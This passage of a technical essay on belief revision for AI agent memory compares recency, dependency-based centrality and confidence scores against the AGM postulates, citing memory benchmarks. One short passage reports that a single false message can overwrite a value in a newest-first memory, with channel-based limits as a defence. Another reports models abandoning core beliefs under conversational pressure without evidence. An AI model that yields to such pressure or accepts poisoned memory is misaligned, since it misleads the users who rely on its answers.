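The same rule dates a conclusion drawn from several records by the oldest record it needs. In the health check example, c ("the health check succeeds") needs a, so it ranks at day 1. But if the agent writes c down on day 10, c becomes the newest record in memory. When the check then fails, the threshold rule keeps only what ranks above day 10. Nothing does, so the agent forgets the port, the firewall, the rule and the colour preference. More generally, if an agent orders its records by date and uses the threshold rule, it discards everything as old as a false record, or older, when it discovers the mistake.

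The linear rule avoids the wipe-out but, as with confidence scores, it can keep a stored conclusion after dropping one of its premises. This is the normal case when beliefs are ordered by recency, because agents write down conclusions after their premises. Agents could solve this by storing links from conclusions to their premises, which dates alone don't provide.

### Where a new belief goes in the order

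An agent that stores no dates can still end up favouring new beliefs over old ones. The problem of iterated revision is how to produce a new entrenchment ordering after each revision, and any method for doing so has to rank the new belief against the old ones.

Jin and Thielscher's *Reinforcement Belief Revision* sets out two extreme answers, which can be described using Grove's spheres. Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 1993, moves only the nearest worlds where the news is true to the centre and keeps the order of the rest. Lexicographic revision, due to Abhaya Nayak, moves every world where the news is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

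A case from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl shows the difference. You see a strange animal that looks like a bird, so you believe that it is a bird. It comes closer and you see that it is red. Then an expert examines it and tells you that it is not a bird after all. You should surely still believe that it is red. If you began with no opinion about the animal, these are the ranks of the worlds just before the expert speaks:

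| World | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, red | 0 | 0 |
| Bird, not red | 1 | 2 |
| Not a bird, red | 2 | 1 |
| Not a bird, not red | 2 | 3 |

Under natural revision, the two worlds where the animal is not a bird tie at rank 2, so you lose your opinion about its colour when you accept the expert's verdict. Under lexicographic revision, the animal is red in the nearest world where it is not a bird, so you still believe it is red.

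Under natural revision, therefore, "red" overrides anything that contradicts it when it arrives, but then has rank 1, the lowest a belief can have. "Bird" has rank 2, so the next conflict favours the older belief. When the reports are consistent with each other, natural revision ranks worlds exactly as the threshold rule would if the oldest report had the highest score, and the colour drowns for the same reason as the user's colour preference did. Jin and Thielscher point out that, under natural revision, a report leaves no trace if the next one contradicts the beliefs it produced, and they reject this as too radical for a general principle.

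Lexicographic revision orders beliefs purely by recency. For an agent that starts with no opinions, it produces the same ordering as the linear rule with dates as scores. It satisfies the Recalcitrance postulate, which requires the agent to keep its latest belief through any further news that is logically consistent with it. Suppose a passing remark in a chat on day 10 suggests that the API has a new host, and the agent then learns that this remark and an engineer's careful test of the firewall are not both right. Recalcitrance requires it to keep the remark and reject the test result. Jin and Thielscher accept the postulate only for an agent with full confidence in the newer information.

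Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates for successive revisions in 1997. Suppose an agent learns p and then q:

- If q entails p, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only q.
- If q contradicts p, the same holds.
- If learning q alone would have left the agent believing p, it still believes p after learning both.
- If learning q alone would not have made the agent reject p, it does not reject p after learning both.

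Natural and lexicographic revision both satisfy all four postulates, so the postulates do not settle the case of the red bird. They do rule out the threshold rule with the newest belief always on top. By the second postulate, a false report that the agent takes back the next day should make no difference, but under this rule the agent loses everything it knew before. Jin and Thielscher address the red bird by adding a postulate of Independence. If learning that the animal is not a bird would not have made the agent reject "red" before it saw the colour, then the agent must keep "red" when it learns this afterwards. Lexicographic revision satisfies Independence, but natural revision does not.

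In *Revision by comparison*, Fermé and Rott (2004) leave the new belief's position in the order open by having the agent accept it at least as firmly as some reference belief the agent already holds. In their example, a colleague tells you that Graham is negotiating with one company, and is as sure of this as of an earlier claim that Graham has an offer from another. If the earlier claim is too weak to overcome your doubts about the negotiations, you don't accept the news, and you give up the earlier claim as well.

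For the red bird, the result depends on the reference belief. If you accept "red" as firmly as "bird", the two tie, and you lose both when the expert speaks. If you accept "red" as firmly as something you are surer of, such as that there is an animal in front of you, you keep the belief that the animal is red. The method needs no numbers or dates, but the agent must be able to name an existing belief that is as certain as the new one.

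Learning theory appears to favour lexicographic revision. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis 2025) summarises results by Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets. Under suitable assumptions, an agent that revises lexicographically can learn the truth wherever any method could, while natural revision sometimes fails. Baltag and Smets found a similar contrast for sequences of reports that are all true. But true reports about an unchanged world never contradict each other, so their order doesn't affect what the agent ends up believing. Lexicographic revision does better there because it ranks every report above the agent's initial guesses, whereas natural revision can rank a guess above a report. This supports preferring evidence to assumptions, but not preferring new evidence to old.

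### A stand-in for reliability

Standard accounts of iterated revision assume a static world and give priority to newer reports. In *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, Delgrande, Dubois and Lang argue that there is no reason to favour newer reports if the world is static. Some reports are more reliable than others, and they argue that the agent should merge them with its beliefs in order of reliability, an approach they call prioritised merging.

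Recency gets the right answer about the bird in Darwiche and Pearl's story because the expert, who knows most, speaks last. If the expert instead examined the animal first, and a passer-by then glanced at it and called it a bird, the evidence would be the same, but an agent that revises lexicographically would end up believing the passer-by. An agent that merges by reliability would believe the expert in either order. Recency works in a static world only to the extent that later reports tend to be better, as they are when someone takes a closer look or corrects a mistake.

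Other work treats recency in much the same way. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) describes agents that both act and observe, and ranks their observations by reliability. It treats more recent observations as more reliable, but calls this "just a convention" that simplifies the exposition, and it acknowledges Delgrande and colleagues' objection. *Dynamics of Beliefs* recommends merging, or a form of revision that can reject its input, when the agent need not believe the new information.

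The Success postulate raises the same problem for a single piece of news, since it obliges the agent to accept whatever arrives. Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern, in *Belief Revision: A Critique* (1996), argued that a theory of belief change has to specify the status of observations, including whether the agent knows they are true or only believes them, and how firmly. This matters when an agent revises by p and later by not-p. If it knows that its observations are true, that can't happen in a static world. If they may be false, Success makes the agent believe the last one. An agent that hears "port 8080" from five colleagues and then "port 9090" from a sixth must believe the sixth, even if the port has never changed.

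This objection applies to the failed check too, since an engineer would probably run the check again before believing the result.

### Where newest-first is enough

Many tests of agent memory cannot distinguish a rule that prefers the newest information from a more sophisticated method. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help*, built Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule with each new report. On 385 questions from LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations on which Park also tested Kumiho, Singh replaced this method with a rule that keeps only the last value written. A model acting as judge marked 72.5% of the answers correct with the simple rule and 69.6% with the full system. The two scored almost the same on a stricter measure of word overlap.

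Part of Singh's explanation is close to Park's own caveat that LoCoMo's questions hardly test contradictions. The other part is that Nous gave every report the same reliability, in which case Bayes' rule itself mostly follows the latest reports.

Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in which people make statements, some false, about a changing attribute. He had a model estimate the reliability of each statement from its wording, so that "confirmed" counted for more than "I think". The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each method identified the current value.

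| Scenario | Last value written | Nous with reliabilities | Model reading every statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, noisy reports | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Reliable and unreliable reports conflict | 25 | 100 | 83 |
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True value hedged, false value asserted | 42 | 0 | 17 |

Newest-first scores perfectly when a value really changes and poorly when the value stays the same and somebody misstates it, as the distinction between update and revision predicts. The perfect scores for Nous are less impressive, because Singh wrote the first four kinds of scenario so that confident statements were true. In the last kind, where confident statements were false, Nous did worse than newest-first.

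An attacker can easily exploit a newest-first rule. In Singh's simulations, one false message always replaced a value that four trusted reports had established. When Nous limited the reliability of each message by the channel it came through, 50 false messages from an untrusted channel had no effect. The limit also made true corrections from such a channel less likely to be accepted, and accuracy on those cases fell from 100% to 54%.

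Nous can also use dates without ranking beliefs by them. A belief that no new report has confirmed becomes less certain over time, at a rate that can differ by attribute. Suppose a port has two possible values, the agent gives one of them 95%, and a belief retains 90% of its weight each day. After a week without news, the figure is about 72%. If beliefs about birthplaces retained nearly 100% each day, they would hardly fade. This seems a better use of age than a single ordering by date, but the LoCoMo runs never triggered it, so Singh has no evidence that it helps.

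### True changes and false contradictions

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested both kinds of contradiction on the same systems. They simulated four years of conversations for 12 invented users, with about 52 sessions and 124 questions per user. Some later statements report a real change, for example in where the user lives. Others contradict a fixed fact, such as the user's birthplace, and are false. A third group of questions concerns preferences that depend on circumstances, like coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

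LangMem, a toolkit that emphasises updating, had the best score of six systems on real changes, at 50%. It tied for the worst score on false contradictions, at 19%, and had the worst on conditional preferences, at 16%. This looks like the effect of a newest-first rule, but the other systems do not show the same trade-off. Memobase scored 41% on real changes and 42% on false contradictions, while Mem0 scored only 12% and 19%. Much of the difference between systems must come from how well they store and find records.

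A memory that retrieved everything perfectly and always kept the newest value would get every question about a real change right and every question about a false contradiction wrong. Since the benchmark has more than five questions about changes for every one about false contradictions, this memory would answer about 85% of them correctly. On a test with the opposite mix, it would score only about 15%. In the false contradictions, the earlier statement is always the true one, so a memory that always kept the oldest value would get them all right. The two groups differ in the kind of attribute involved, and an agent could learn, without consulting any dates, that birthplaces don't change.

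In teams, who made a decision can matter more than when it was made. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents HiCoMER, a memory system that separates a team's decisions from its members' own notes. When two retrieved memories conflict, HiCoMER scores each by whether it is a team decision, whether it is still valid, and how recently the system edited it. Because the score is a weighted sum, the date serves only to break ties between memories of the same type and validity if its weight is small.

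Shi and colleagues simulated the records of biomedical projects and inserted 621 conflicts. Of these, 370 were between records from the same short period, so dates are little help in resolving them. On one of the two sets of projects, they compared HiCoMER with eight other methods. One of these kept only a window of recent memories, and 24% of its top five results were outdated, against 46% for a plain search by similarity. But it also recovered only 49% of the relevant team decisions, the lowest share of any method, because a decision can be old and still in force. HiCoMER recovered 85% of the decisions, and 14% of its top five results were outdated.

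These figures don't isolate the effect of giving the date lower priority, because HiCoMER also trains a model to rewrite memories that newer decisions have superseded. Without that step, its share of outdated results rose to 30%, higher than the window's.

### When the agent cannot see the conflict

An ordering helps only after the agent has noticed that two beliefs conflict. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later says they broke a leg at basketball, without mentioning cycling. The paper tests each scenario with a question about whether the old belief still holds, a request that takes it for granted, and a request that the agent can handle well only by taking the change into account.

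In these scenarios the later remark is always the one to trust, so a newest-first rule should suit them perfectly. Yet the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got only 55% right overall. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. GPT-4o mini scored 8.7% when it read the conversation directly. Of five memory systems running on the same model, four scored lower than that, and the best, LightMem, reached 17.8%.

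LightMem's records show that when the user asked directly about the old belief, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but ranked the old evidence first in 88% of them. When it stored a new remark, the old one was among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, yet it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. The dates were available, but the system hadn't identified a conflict to apply them to. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMEM, which decides whether to keep older memories, drop them or mark them uncertain each time it stores a remark. On the same small model it reached 68%. Most of its advantage over Gemini came from refusing requests built on outdated assumptions, and it was weaker at adapting its advice unprompted.

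Even if the agent noticed the conflict, ranking all its beliefs by date could lead it to the wrong revision. The two remarks contradict each other only given the common-sense belief that people with broken legs don't cycle to work. That belief would be the oldest of the three, so the agent would give it up and go on planning bicycle routes.

An agent's newest record can be out of date because the world has changed and nobody has told the agent. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulations with separate clocks for when a fact changes, when the agent hears that an answer was wrong, and when the system refreshes its memory. The agent learns from a complaint that a stored fact did harm, but not what the new fact is. It then has to decide whether to distrust only that fact or its whole memory, since a user who has moved to another city probably has a new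 commute too.

RegimeCouncil runs both policies. The first relies on the latest feedback about the fact in question, which is recency applied to outcomes instead of records. The second pools the 32 latest outcomes across all facts. The system follows the first policy unless the second has recently done better. In all 30 settings, it beat the better of the two policies, by a median of 7.3 percentage points on the questions where they disagreed. Over all questions, the gain was about 2 points in the main tests.

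Kang and colleagues removed explicit dates from the conversations so that a model could not find the current value by looking for the latest date. Their results therefore give little evidence of how well recency works when a newer record exists, but they do show how important it is to refresh memory promptly. When the system refreshed its memory after each pass through the facts, an agent that always trusted the stored record was right 93% of the time, and the router did not improve on this. With longer gaps of 2 to 12 passes, the router gained between 0.5 and 5.6 points.

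## Structural centrality

Structural centrality ranks beliefs by how many others depend on them, so that the agent gives up the ones with the fewest dependents. If the API's port number is wrong, every plan that uses it is wrong too, whereas a mistake about the user's favourite colours affects almost nothing else. The date when the agent recorded a belief doesn't show how many others now depend on it.

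### Quine's web of belief

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine (1951) argued that experience never tests a statement on its own. A person's beliefs, from local geography to the laws of logic, form a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, some belief has to change, but logic leaves a wide choice of which. People can keep any statement by changing enough others, if necessary by claiming that they hallucinated. They can also revise any statement, including a law of logic.

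In practice, people choose which beliefs to revise in fairly predictable ways, because they tend to "disturb the total system as little as possible". Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, then walks down it and finds none, gives up that belief and keeps their beliefs about physics.

For Quine, a statement lies near the edge if certain experiences would lead people to revise it rather than other statements, and it is central if no particular experience singles it out. This is narrower than defining central beliefs as those with the most dependents. Much like Rott's account of entrenchment as a disposition, Quine's definition describes which beliefs people give up without explaining why.

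Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, looks for the explanation in Quine's other writings, including a remark that changes to logic would "reverberate intolerably". A law's generality is not enough to explain this, because someone can reject a law of logic and keep most of its instances. On Carlson's account, the damage comes from the inferences people have made with the law. If they reject it, they must find another reason for each conclusion they drew with it or give that conclusion up.

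Carlson's explanation comes close to counting a belief's dependents, though only those with no other support. Carlson also notes that, besides central beliefs, people are reluctant to give up observations, because a theory gets its empirical content from them.

### Counting dependents

In a memory graph like Kumiho's, a link runs from each conclusion to each of its premises, and a record's in-degree is the number of links that point to it. In the health check example, the port number a has an in-degree of 5, the rule r has 3, the firewall setting b has 1 and the colour preference d has 0.

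Suppose the agent now writes down its conclusion c, that the health check succeeds, and links it to a, b and r. Each premise gains a dependent, but c has none, so c scores below all three. This violates the postulates, because a, b and r together entail c, so c must rank at least as high as the weakest of them.

The same thing happens at the end of every chain of deductions, because the last conclusion has no dependents and each of its premises has at least one. Counting indirect dependents extends the problem to the whole chain. A premise's dependents then include the conclusion and everything that rests on it, so every premise scores higher than anything the agent derives from it. When a single premise entails a conclusion, this is the reverse of what Dominance requires. The postulates do allow a conclusion to rank below premises that make it reasonable without entailing it. For example,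 a plan for decorating a room can rank below the user's favourite colour, which does not entail the plan.

The conflict arises because in-degree measures what the agent would lose by rejecting a belief, while entrenchment also depends on what the agent would have to reject first. Very little rests on c, but the agent cannot reject c without rejecting something that c rests on.

Records with no dependents create a second conflict. By minimality, the lowest rank belongs to exactly the sentences the agent does not believe. The colour preference has an in-degree of 0, so it gets the lowest rank even though the agent believes it. Adding one to every record's score solves this without changing the order.

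The agent can resolve the first conflict by scoring only the records it did not infer from others and using an extension rule to rank everything else. The table shows the result with the threshold rule, which ranks c level with its weakest premise.

| Belief | In-degree at first | In-degree after the agent records c | Repaired rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| r | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
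| c | not recorded | 0 | 3 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The repaired ranking satisfies all five postulates if logical truths rank above everything else. However, the agent now decides what to give up by looking only at its underived records. Doyle (1992) reports in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that Gärdenfors objected to a similar restriction because nothing ensures that basic beliefs are more valuable than the ones they support. If the agent has run the health check a hundred times and it succeeded each time, c may be the agent's best-supported belief. A conclusion with its own evidence should therefore be scored separately.

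The repair also has to count indirect dependents. If the agent builds ten plans on c, their links point to c, so the plans would go uncounted if c were simply left unscored. But these plans rest on a, b and r alike, so they add the same amount to each premise's score. The order among the three premises therefore depends only on records unrelated to c.

Most isolated facts have no dependents, so they all tie in the ordering. Under the threshold rule, if the user starts to prefer warm colours, the agent gives up d and every other record that nothing depends on. Nebel's prioritised rule avoids this loss.

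### The firewall gets the blame

When the check fails, the linear rule keeps a, r and d and gives up b, which has the fewest dependents of the three premises. The agent concludes that the firewall is blocking port 8080, so the engineer inspects the firewall.

This is the right place to look only if the firewall is at fault. b ranks lowest only because the agent has needed the firewall setting for one thing and the port number for many. The ranking does not depend on how often firewall settings change or how carefully anyone checked this one.

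Now suppose the engineer tests the firewall and reports that it is open. The agent believes a, r and that the check failed, which together imply that the firewall is closed, so it must give up one of them. Nothing depends on the new record of the failed check, so the linear rule drops it, even though that observation started the search. The agent now believes b again, and a, b and r entail c, so it concludes that the health check succeeds.

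When an observation enters memory, no other beliefs depend on it yet, so a centrality ordering makes it the easiest belief to discard in the next conflict. Quine, by contrast, thought that people guard observations closely. An agent that uses centrality would have to rank its observations separately, or at least protect recent ones.

### Links and evidence

In-degree overvalues weak connections, as Park feared, because it counts a passing mention as much as a proof. StateGraph, the memory system by Wang and colleagues, grades its links. For each link, a model judges whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise failed and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the conclusion would fail. It is weak if the premise adds support but the conclusion would only become uncertain or would survive on other evidence. If the premise makes no difference, StateGraph discards the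 link. StateGraph does not use these grades to rank beliefs, but an agent could do so by counting only strict links.

Grading does not help with duplicates. If a nightly job writes the same summary five times and links each copy to b, b's in-degree rises from 1 to 6, above a's 5 and r's 3. When the check fails, the agent therefore gives up r and looks for a hung process instead of a closed firewall, although nobody has learned anything new about the firewall.

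Older beliefs have also had more time to gather links. In the example, a has been in memory since day 1 and has the most dependents. Centrality therefore tends to protect beliefs just because they are old, which is the opposite of recency's bias.

A more basic objection is that the amount of revision a change would require is not evidence against the change. An agent that has built five plans on port 8080 would have built the same five if the port number had been wrong. A belief or plan that depends on a premise is evidence for it only if the agent has tested that belief or plan and it could have failed. If the agent has connected to port 8080 every day for a month, that is a good reason to believe the port number is right, but it would be better to count the successful connections than the dependency links.

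Defenders of centrality can reply that avoiding disturbance is itself a reason. Acquiring information takes effort, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Doyle quotes, held that people are justified in continuing to accept something "in the absence of a special reason not to". But this principle applies to beliefs that nothing has challenged. After the failed check, a, b and r are all under suspicion, and the agent has to give up at least one.

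Even so, a simple calculation gives the reply some support. Suppose that exactly one of a, b and r is false, that each is equally likely to be the false one, and that no record depends on more than one of them. If the agent drops a true premise, it needlessly loses the records that depend on it, and if it keeps a false one, it goes on using records that are wrong. If each record lost or wrongly used counts as one unit of loss, the expected loss is about 3.3 for dropping b, 4 for dropping r and 4.7 for dropping a. The agent should therefore drop the least central premise, as Quine's maxim suggests.

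But if using a wrong record does three units of harm, the totals become 8.7 for b, 8 for r and 7.3 for a, and the agent should drop the most central premise. With three suspects, the order reverses when using a wrong record does more than twice as much harm as losing a good one, which may well be true for an agent that runs a web service. The calculation also assumes that the premises are equally likely to be false. If the agent knows that one is more likely to be false, that knowledge should normally count for more than the number of links.

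In-degree is a poor measure of disturbance. All five records that depend on the port number, a, might have other support, so that the agent could give up a without losing any other record, while the single record that depends on b might be a plan that forty others depend on. To measure disturbance, the agent has to work out which records it would lose.

### What falls with a premise

Dependency tracking uses the same links to do this. Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system represents beliefs as nodes with attached reasons. A reason can list nodes that the agent must believe and nodes that it must not believe for the conclusion to hold. The system marks a node as believed only if a non-circular chain of valid reasons leads to it. When the agent withdraws a reason, the system drops the conclusion unless another reason still supports it. If the firewall closes, for example, the system drops c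 and anything supported only by c, but keeps the colour preference.

Finding a false premise from a failed conclusion is harder. Doyle's system did not represent what its nodes meant, so the program using it had to mark which ones were contradictions. A second component then traced the contradiction back to its assumptions and defeated one that none of the others rested on. Since a, b and r do not rest on each other, any of them could be defeated. If the agent had stored them as firm premises rather than assumptions, the system would have left the contradiction in place.

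Doyle also suggested deriving entrenchment from reasons, so that p ranks no higher than q if removing all the reasons for q would also remove p. This definition ranks c strictly below a, b and r, which conflicts with the postulates in the same way that in-degree did. The three premises cannot be compared, because removing the reasons for one does not affect the other two. Doyle proposed adding reasons that describe the logical relations between beliefs to restore the logic.

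Gärdenfors hoped that an entrenchment ordering would make stored reasons unnecessary. In his example, an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If Oscar wears it only because of the rain, an agent that gives up the first belief should also give up the second, and the ordering can encode this in how it ranks disjunctions. By the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's definition, the first belief is then a reason for the second, because giving up the first removes the second. Doyle objected that this definition fails when a belief has two independent reasons. The agent keeps the belief after giving up either one, so neither counts as a reason.

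Wang and colleagues describe their system PACMI as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. Each record is in one of four states. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the record of the old address becomes "superseded", a claim that rests on it becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. In one comparison, it answered all of the historical questions correctly, while a system that rewrote old memories in place answered 42% correctly.

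PACMI answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, against 90% for the best alternative, but this gain probably owes little to the links. When Wang and colleagues stopped PACMI from following them, errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each test involved only six old memories, and the model saw up to five records at a time, so it could usually work out the consequences without the links. Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a far larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions with such assumptions. The benchmark also supplied the links, so the result doesn't show that an agent could find them.

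StateGraph finds its own links. Wang and colleagues tested how well it identifies the records that a change affects, comparing it on 50 invented cases with their own version of CUPMEM, the prototype from the STALE benchmark. StateGraph led by 6.9 percentage points when these records were one step from the change, and by 26 points when they were three or more steps away. Like Doyle's system, StateGraph looks for other support before it withdraws a conclusion. If a weakly linked conclusion loses a premise and has no other support, StateGraph marks it as uncertain.

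PACMI would still mishandle the failed check, because it updates a derived record only when one of its premises changes. Unless the model judged that the failure also contradicted a premise, c would stay active and the agent would go on believing that the check succeeds.

### Do language models protect central beliefs?

Many agents leave these choices to a language model, so it matters whether models already protect their more central beliefs. Kim and Thorne (2024) ran an early test, inspired by Quine, in *Epistemology of Language Models*. They collected 1,709 general facts, mostly from school science, and paired each with an observation that seemed to contradict it, such as a shark in a freshwater lake. In one task, models chose between an explanation that rejected the general fact and one that kept it by citing special circumstances or a mistaken observation. In the other, they chose whether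 to revise the fact or the assumption that no special circumstances applied.

GPT-4 protected the general fact in 79.5% of cases in the first task and only 15.6% in the second. Both tasks pose essentially the same choice, so no single ordering of the beliefs explains both results. The wording of the second task may have confused the models, since they had to revise a denial to protect the fact. Of five people who did the second task, three protected the fact more than half the time, and the other two still did so more often than the models, which are now long out of date.

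Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, distinguish certainty from centrality, which Kim and Thorne do not. A belief is certain if the agent holds it strongly, and central if giving it up would force changes to many other beliefs, inferences and trusted sources. A belief can be certain without being central. The most central beliefs help determine what counts as evidence, and people do not normally test them.

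The study used five propositions: that two and two make four, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The last was the least central. A user asserted the opposite of a proposition, the model rejected it, and the user then kept pressing the model in conversation without offering any evidence about the claim itself. The model counted as giving way if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement.

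All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Eight successors in February 2026 were more resistant, and some rejected the kind of pressure that had worked on the earlier ones, but Sokol and colleagues still got every model to give way. They concluded that the models kept a claim only as long as they could answer the latest argument. One would expect a person who treated the claim as central to keep it and admit to having no answer.

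This is good evidence that being central to human knowledge does not guarantee that a model will hold on to a belief, but it does not show that centrality has no effect. A single failure in five attempts was enough to count, and Sokol and colleagues did not run the same conversations about ordinary, peripheral beliefs. They chose the propositions for their place in human knowledge and did not measure how much depends on them inside the models. They also tested no people and none of today's leading models.

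Models have trouble with dependencies in the other direction too. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if no candidate had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and every model chose B. The user then withdrew the statement about priority. In half of the cases, B also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same. The models got 46.7% of those cases right, compared with 93.1% of the cases in which the answer should have changed.

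The models tended to drop the conclusion along with its first reason, even though a second reason remained. Truth maintenance systems have avoided this mistake since 1979. When the models wrote out a short chain of reasoning before answering, their score on these cases rose to 74.5%. Instructions to reconsider the remaining evidence added only about 3 percentage points on average across four sets of problems. Training on this kind of problem helped much more, but the improvement carried over only partly to other kinds.

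All ten models had at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. For now, an agent that stores its reasons can leave this step to an ordinary program, which will keep B because the score still supports it.

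## Confidence scores

A confidence score directly estimates how likely a belief is to be true, unlike a date or a dependency count. If one of three premises must be false, it seems sensible to give up the least likely one. But even perfect probabilities do not order sentences as the entrenchment postulates require, and the probabilities that language models produce are imperfect.

### Perfect probabilities

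Suppose the scores in the health check example are exact probabilities. The port number a is right with probability 0.8, the firewall setting b is right with probability 0.9, and the two are independent. The score of 0.6 for r most naturally means that the check succeeds 60% of the time when a and b are both true. Suppose also that it always fails when either is false.

The chance that a, b and r are all true is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.432. Conjunctiveness requires the conjunction to rank as high as the weakest of the three, but it is less probable than any of them. The agent believes the check will succeed, because this follows from three things it believes, but it should bet on failure.

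The gap grows with the number of beliefs. If fifty independent beliefs each have probability 0.95, the probability that all are true is only about 0.08. One proposal, often attributed to John Locke, is that an agent believes whatever is more probable than some threshold. Rott's *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* (2017) names two serious drawbacks: an agent can believe two sentences without believing their conjunction, and its beliefs can contradict each other. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would believe each of the fifty and also believe that at least one of them is false, since that has probability 0.92.

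Probability satisfies Transitivity, and it satisfies Dominance because a consequence is never less probable than a sentence that entails it. But it satisfies Conjunctiveness only in the trivial case where the agent is certain whether each sentence is true or false. For any sentence p, "p and not-p" has probability 0, so Conjunctiveness requires either p or not-p to have probability 0.

### Necessity measures

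The numbers that do fit the postulates come from possibility theory. Dubois and Prade (1996), in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*, describe entrenchment as "nothing but a qualitative necessity measure". Building such a measure starts with assigning each world a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one world at 1. A sentence is as possible as the most possible world where it is true. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation.

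The necessity of a conjunction is the lower of its conjuncts' necessities. The reason is the same as with Grove's spheres, since possibility falls as distance from the centre grows. Conversely, any numbers from 0 to 1 that rank sentences as the postulates require must give a conjunction the lower of its conjuncts' values, which makes them a necessity measure if the language is finite.

Necessity and probability differ most in the middle of the scale. The probabilities of p and not-p add up to 1, but at least one of the two always has necessity 0, and both do when the agent has no opinion. The colour preference d has a score of 0.5. If this is a probability, the user is as likely as not to prefer cool colours, so the agent has no reason to believe d, but if it is a necessity, the agent believes d with moderate firmness.

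The threshold rule from Section 4 treats the scores as lower bounds on necessity. An agent that applies it to a model's probabilities will therefore accept as beliefs some records to which the model assigns a probability below one half.

### Ranks and the strength of news

Spohn's ranking theory uses whole numbers instead. Each world gets a rank, which is a grade of disbelief, and at least one world has rank 0. A sentence has the rank of the lowest-ranked world where it is true, and the agent believes p when not-p ranks above 0. The rank of not-p is p's entrenchment. Section 2 numbered the worlds of the health check the same way, but used only the order of the numbers.

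In ranking theory the distances between ranks matter too. The rank of q given p is the rank of "p and q" minus the rank of p. Ranks 1, 2 and 3 can be thought of as probabilities of roughly a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth. The largest of such probabilities dominates their sum, which is why "p or q" has the lower of the ranks of p and q. Dubois and Prade show that ranks convert directly into degrees of possibility, with rank n becoming 2 to the power of minus n. Huber's *Belief Revision II* (2013) adds that ranks, unlike probabilities, can always keep logical truths above everything else, as Maximality requires, however many possibilities there are.

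Huber argues in *Ranking Theory* that iterated revision (Section 6) needs these numbers, partly because evidence can weaken a belief without removing it. A football fan who learns that the team's captain is unfit may still expect a win, but less firmly. Jin and Thielscher's notion of independence, also from Section 6, would class the captain's fitness and the match result as independent because the fan still expects a win. Huber objects that this notion makes too many sentences independent of each other.

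Spohn solves this by giving each piece of news a strength. If the agent learns p with strength n, it shifts the ranks of all the worlds where p is true by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. It also shifts the worlds where p is false by a uniform amount, so that their lowest rank becomes n. The result is a complete new ordering, which the agent can revise in the same way when it next learns something.

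So it matters what the strength refers to. Suppose an agent believes with degree 0.9 that the firewall is open, then reads a vague remark to the same effect, which it scores at 0.6. If 0.6 is the degree the belief should end up with, the agent becomes less sure after reading only supporting evidence. Dubois and Prade contrast this with treating the remark as an unreliable report, in which case the ordinal version of their rule leaves the belief at 0.9. On both readings, however, a remark scored at 0.6 that the firewall is closed would overturn the belief.

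Prakash Shenoy's variant of Spohn's rule avoids this by adding strengths together. If each report from the six colleagues in Section 6 has strength 1, then after five of them say that the API is on port 8080, the worlds where it is elsewhere are at rank 5. When the sixth says 9090, the worlds where the API is on 9090 drop only to rank 4, so the agent still believes 8080.

The agent then needs a strength for every report. Spohn (2009) describes how to measure an agent's ranks from the way its beliefs change, but this method recovers the ranks the agent already has and doesn't show whether they are sensible.

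### Beliefs that stay probable

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory derives an AGM ordering from probabilities. According to *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025), a hypothesis is stable if it stays highly probable when the agent learns anything consistent with it. The agent believes everything that follows from the strongest stable hypothesis.

If "highly probable" means more likely than not, a set of worlds is stable if each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it put together. Leitgeb proved this test, and *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2026) uses it throughout. Of any two stable sets, one must contain the other. Otherwise each would have a world that the other lacked, and each of those two worlds would have to be more probable than the other. Stable sets can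 therefore serve as Grove's spheres, and revision with them satisfies the eight AGM postulates.

The table applies the test to the health check, with the worlds in order of probability.

| World | Probability | Total for the worlds below it | Is the set down to this row stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b true, check succeeds | 0.432 | 0.568 | No |
| a and b true, check fails | 0.288 | 0.280 | Yes |
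| a false, b true, check fails | 0.180 | 0.100 | Yes |
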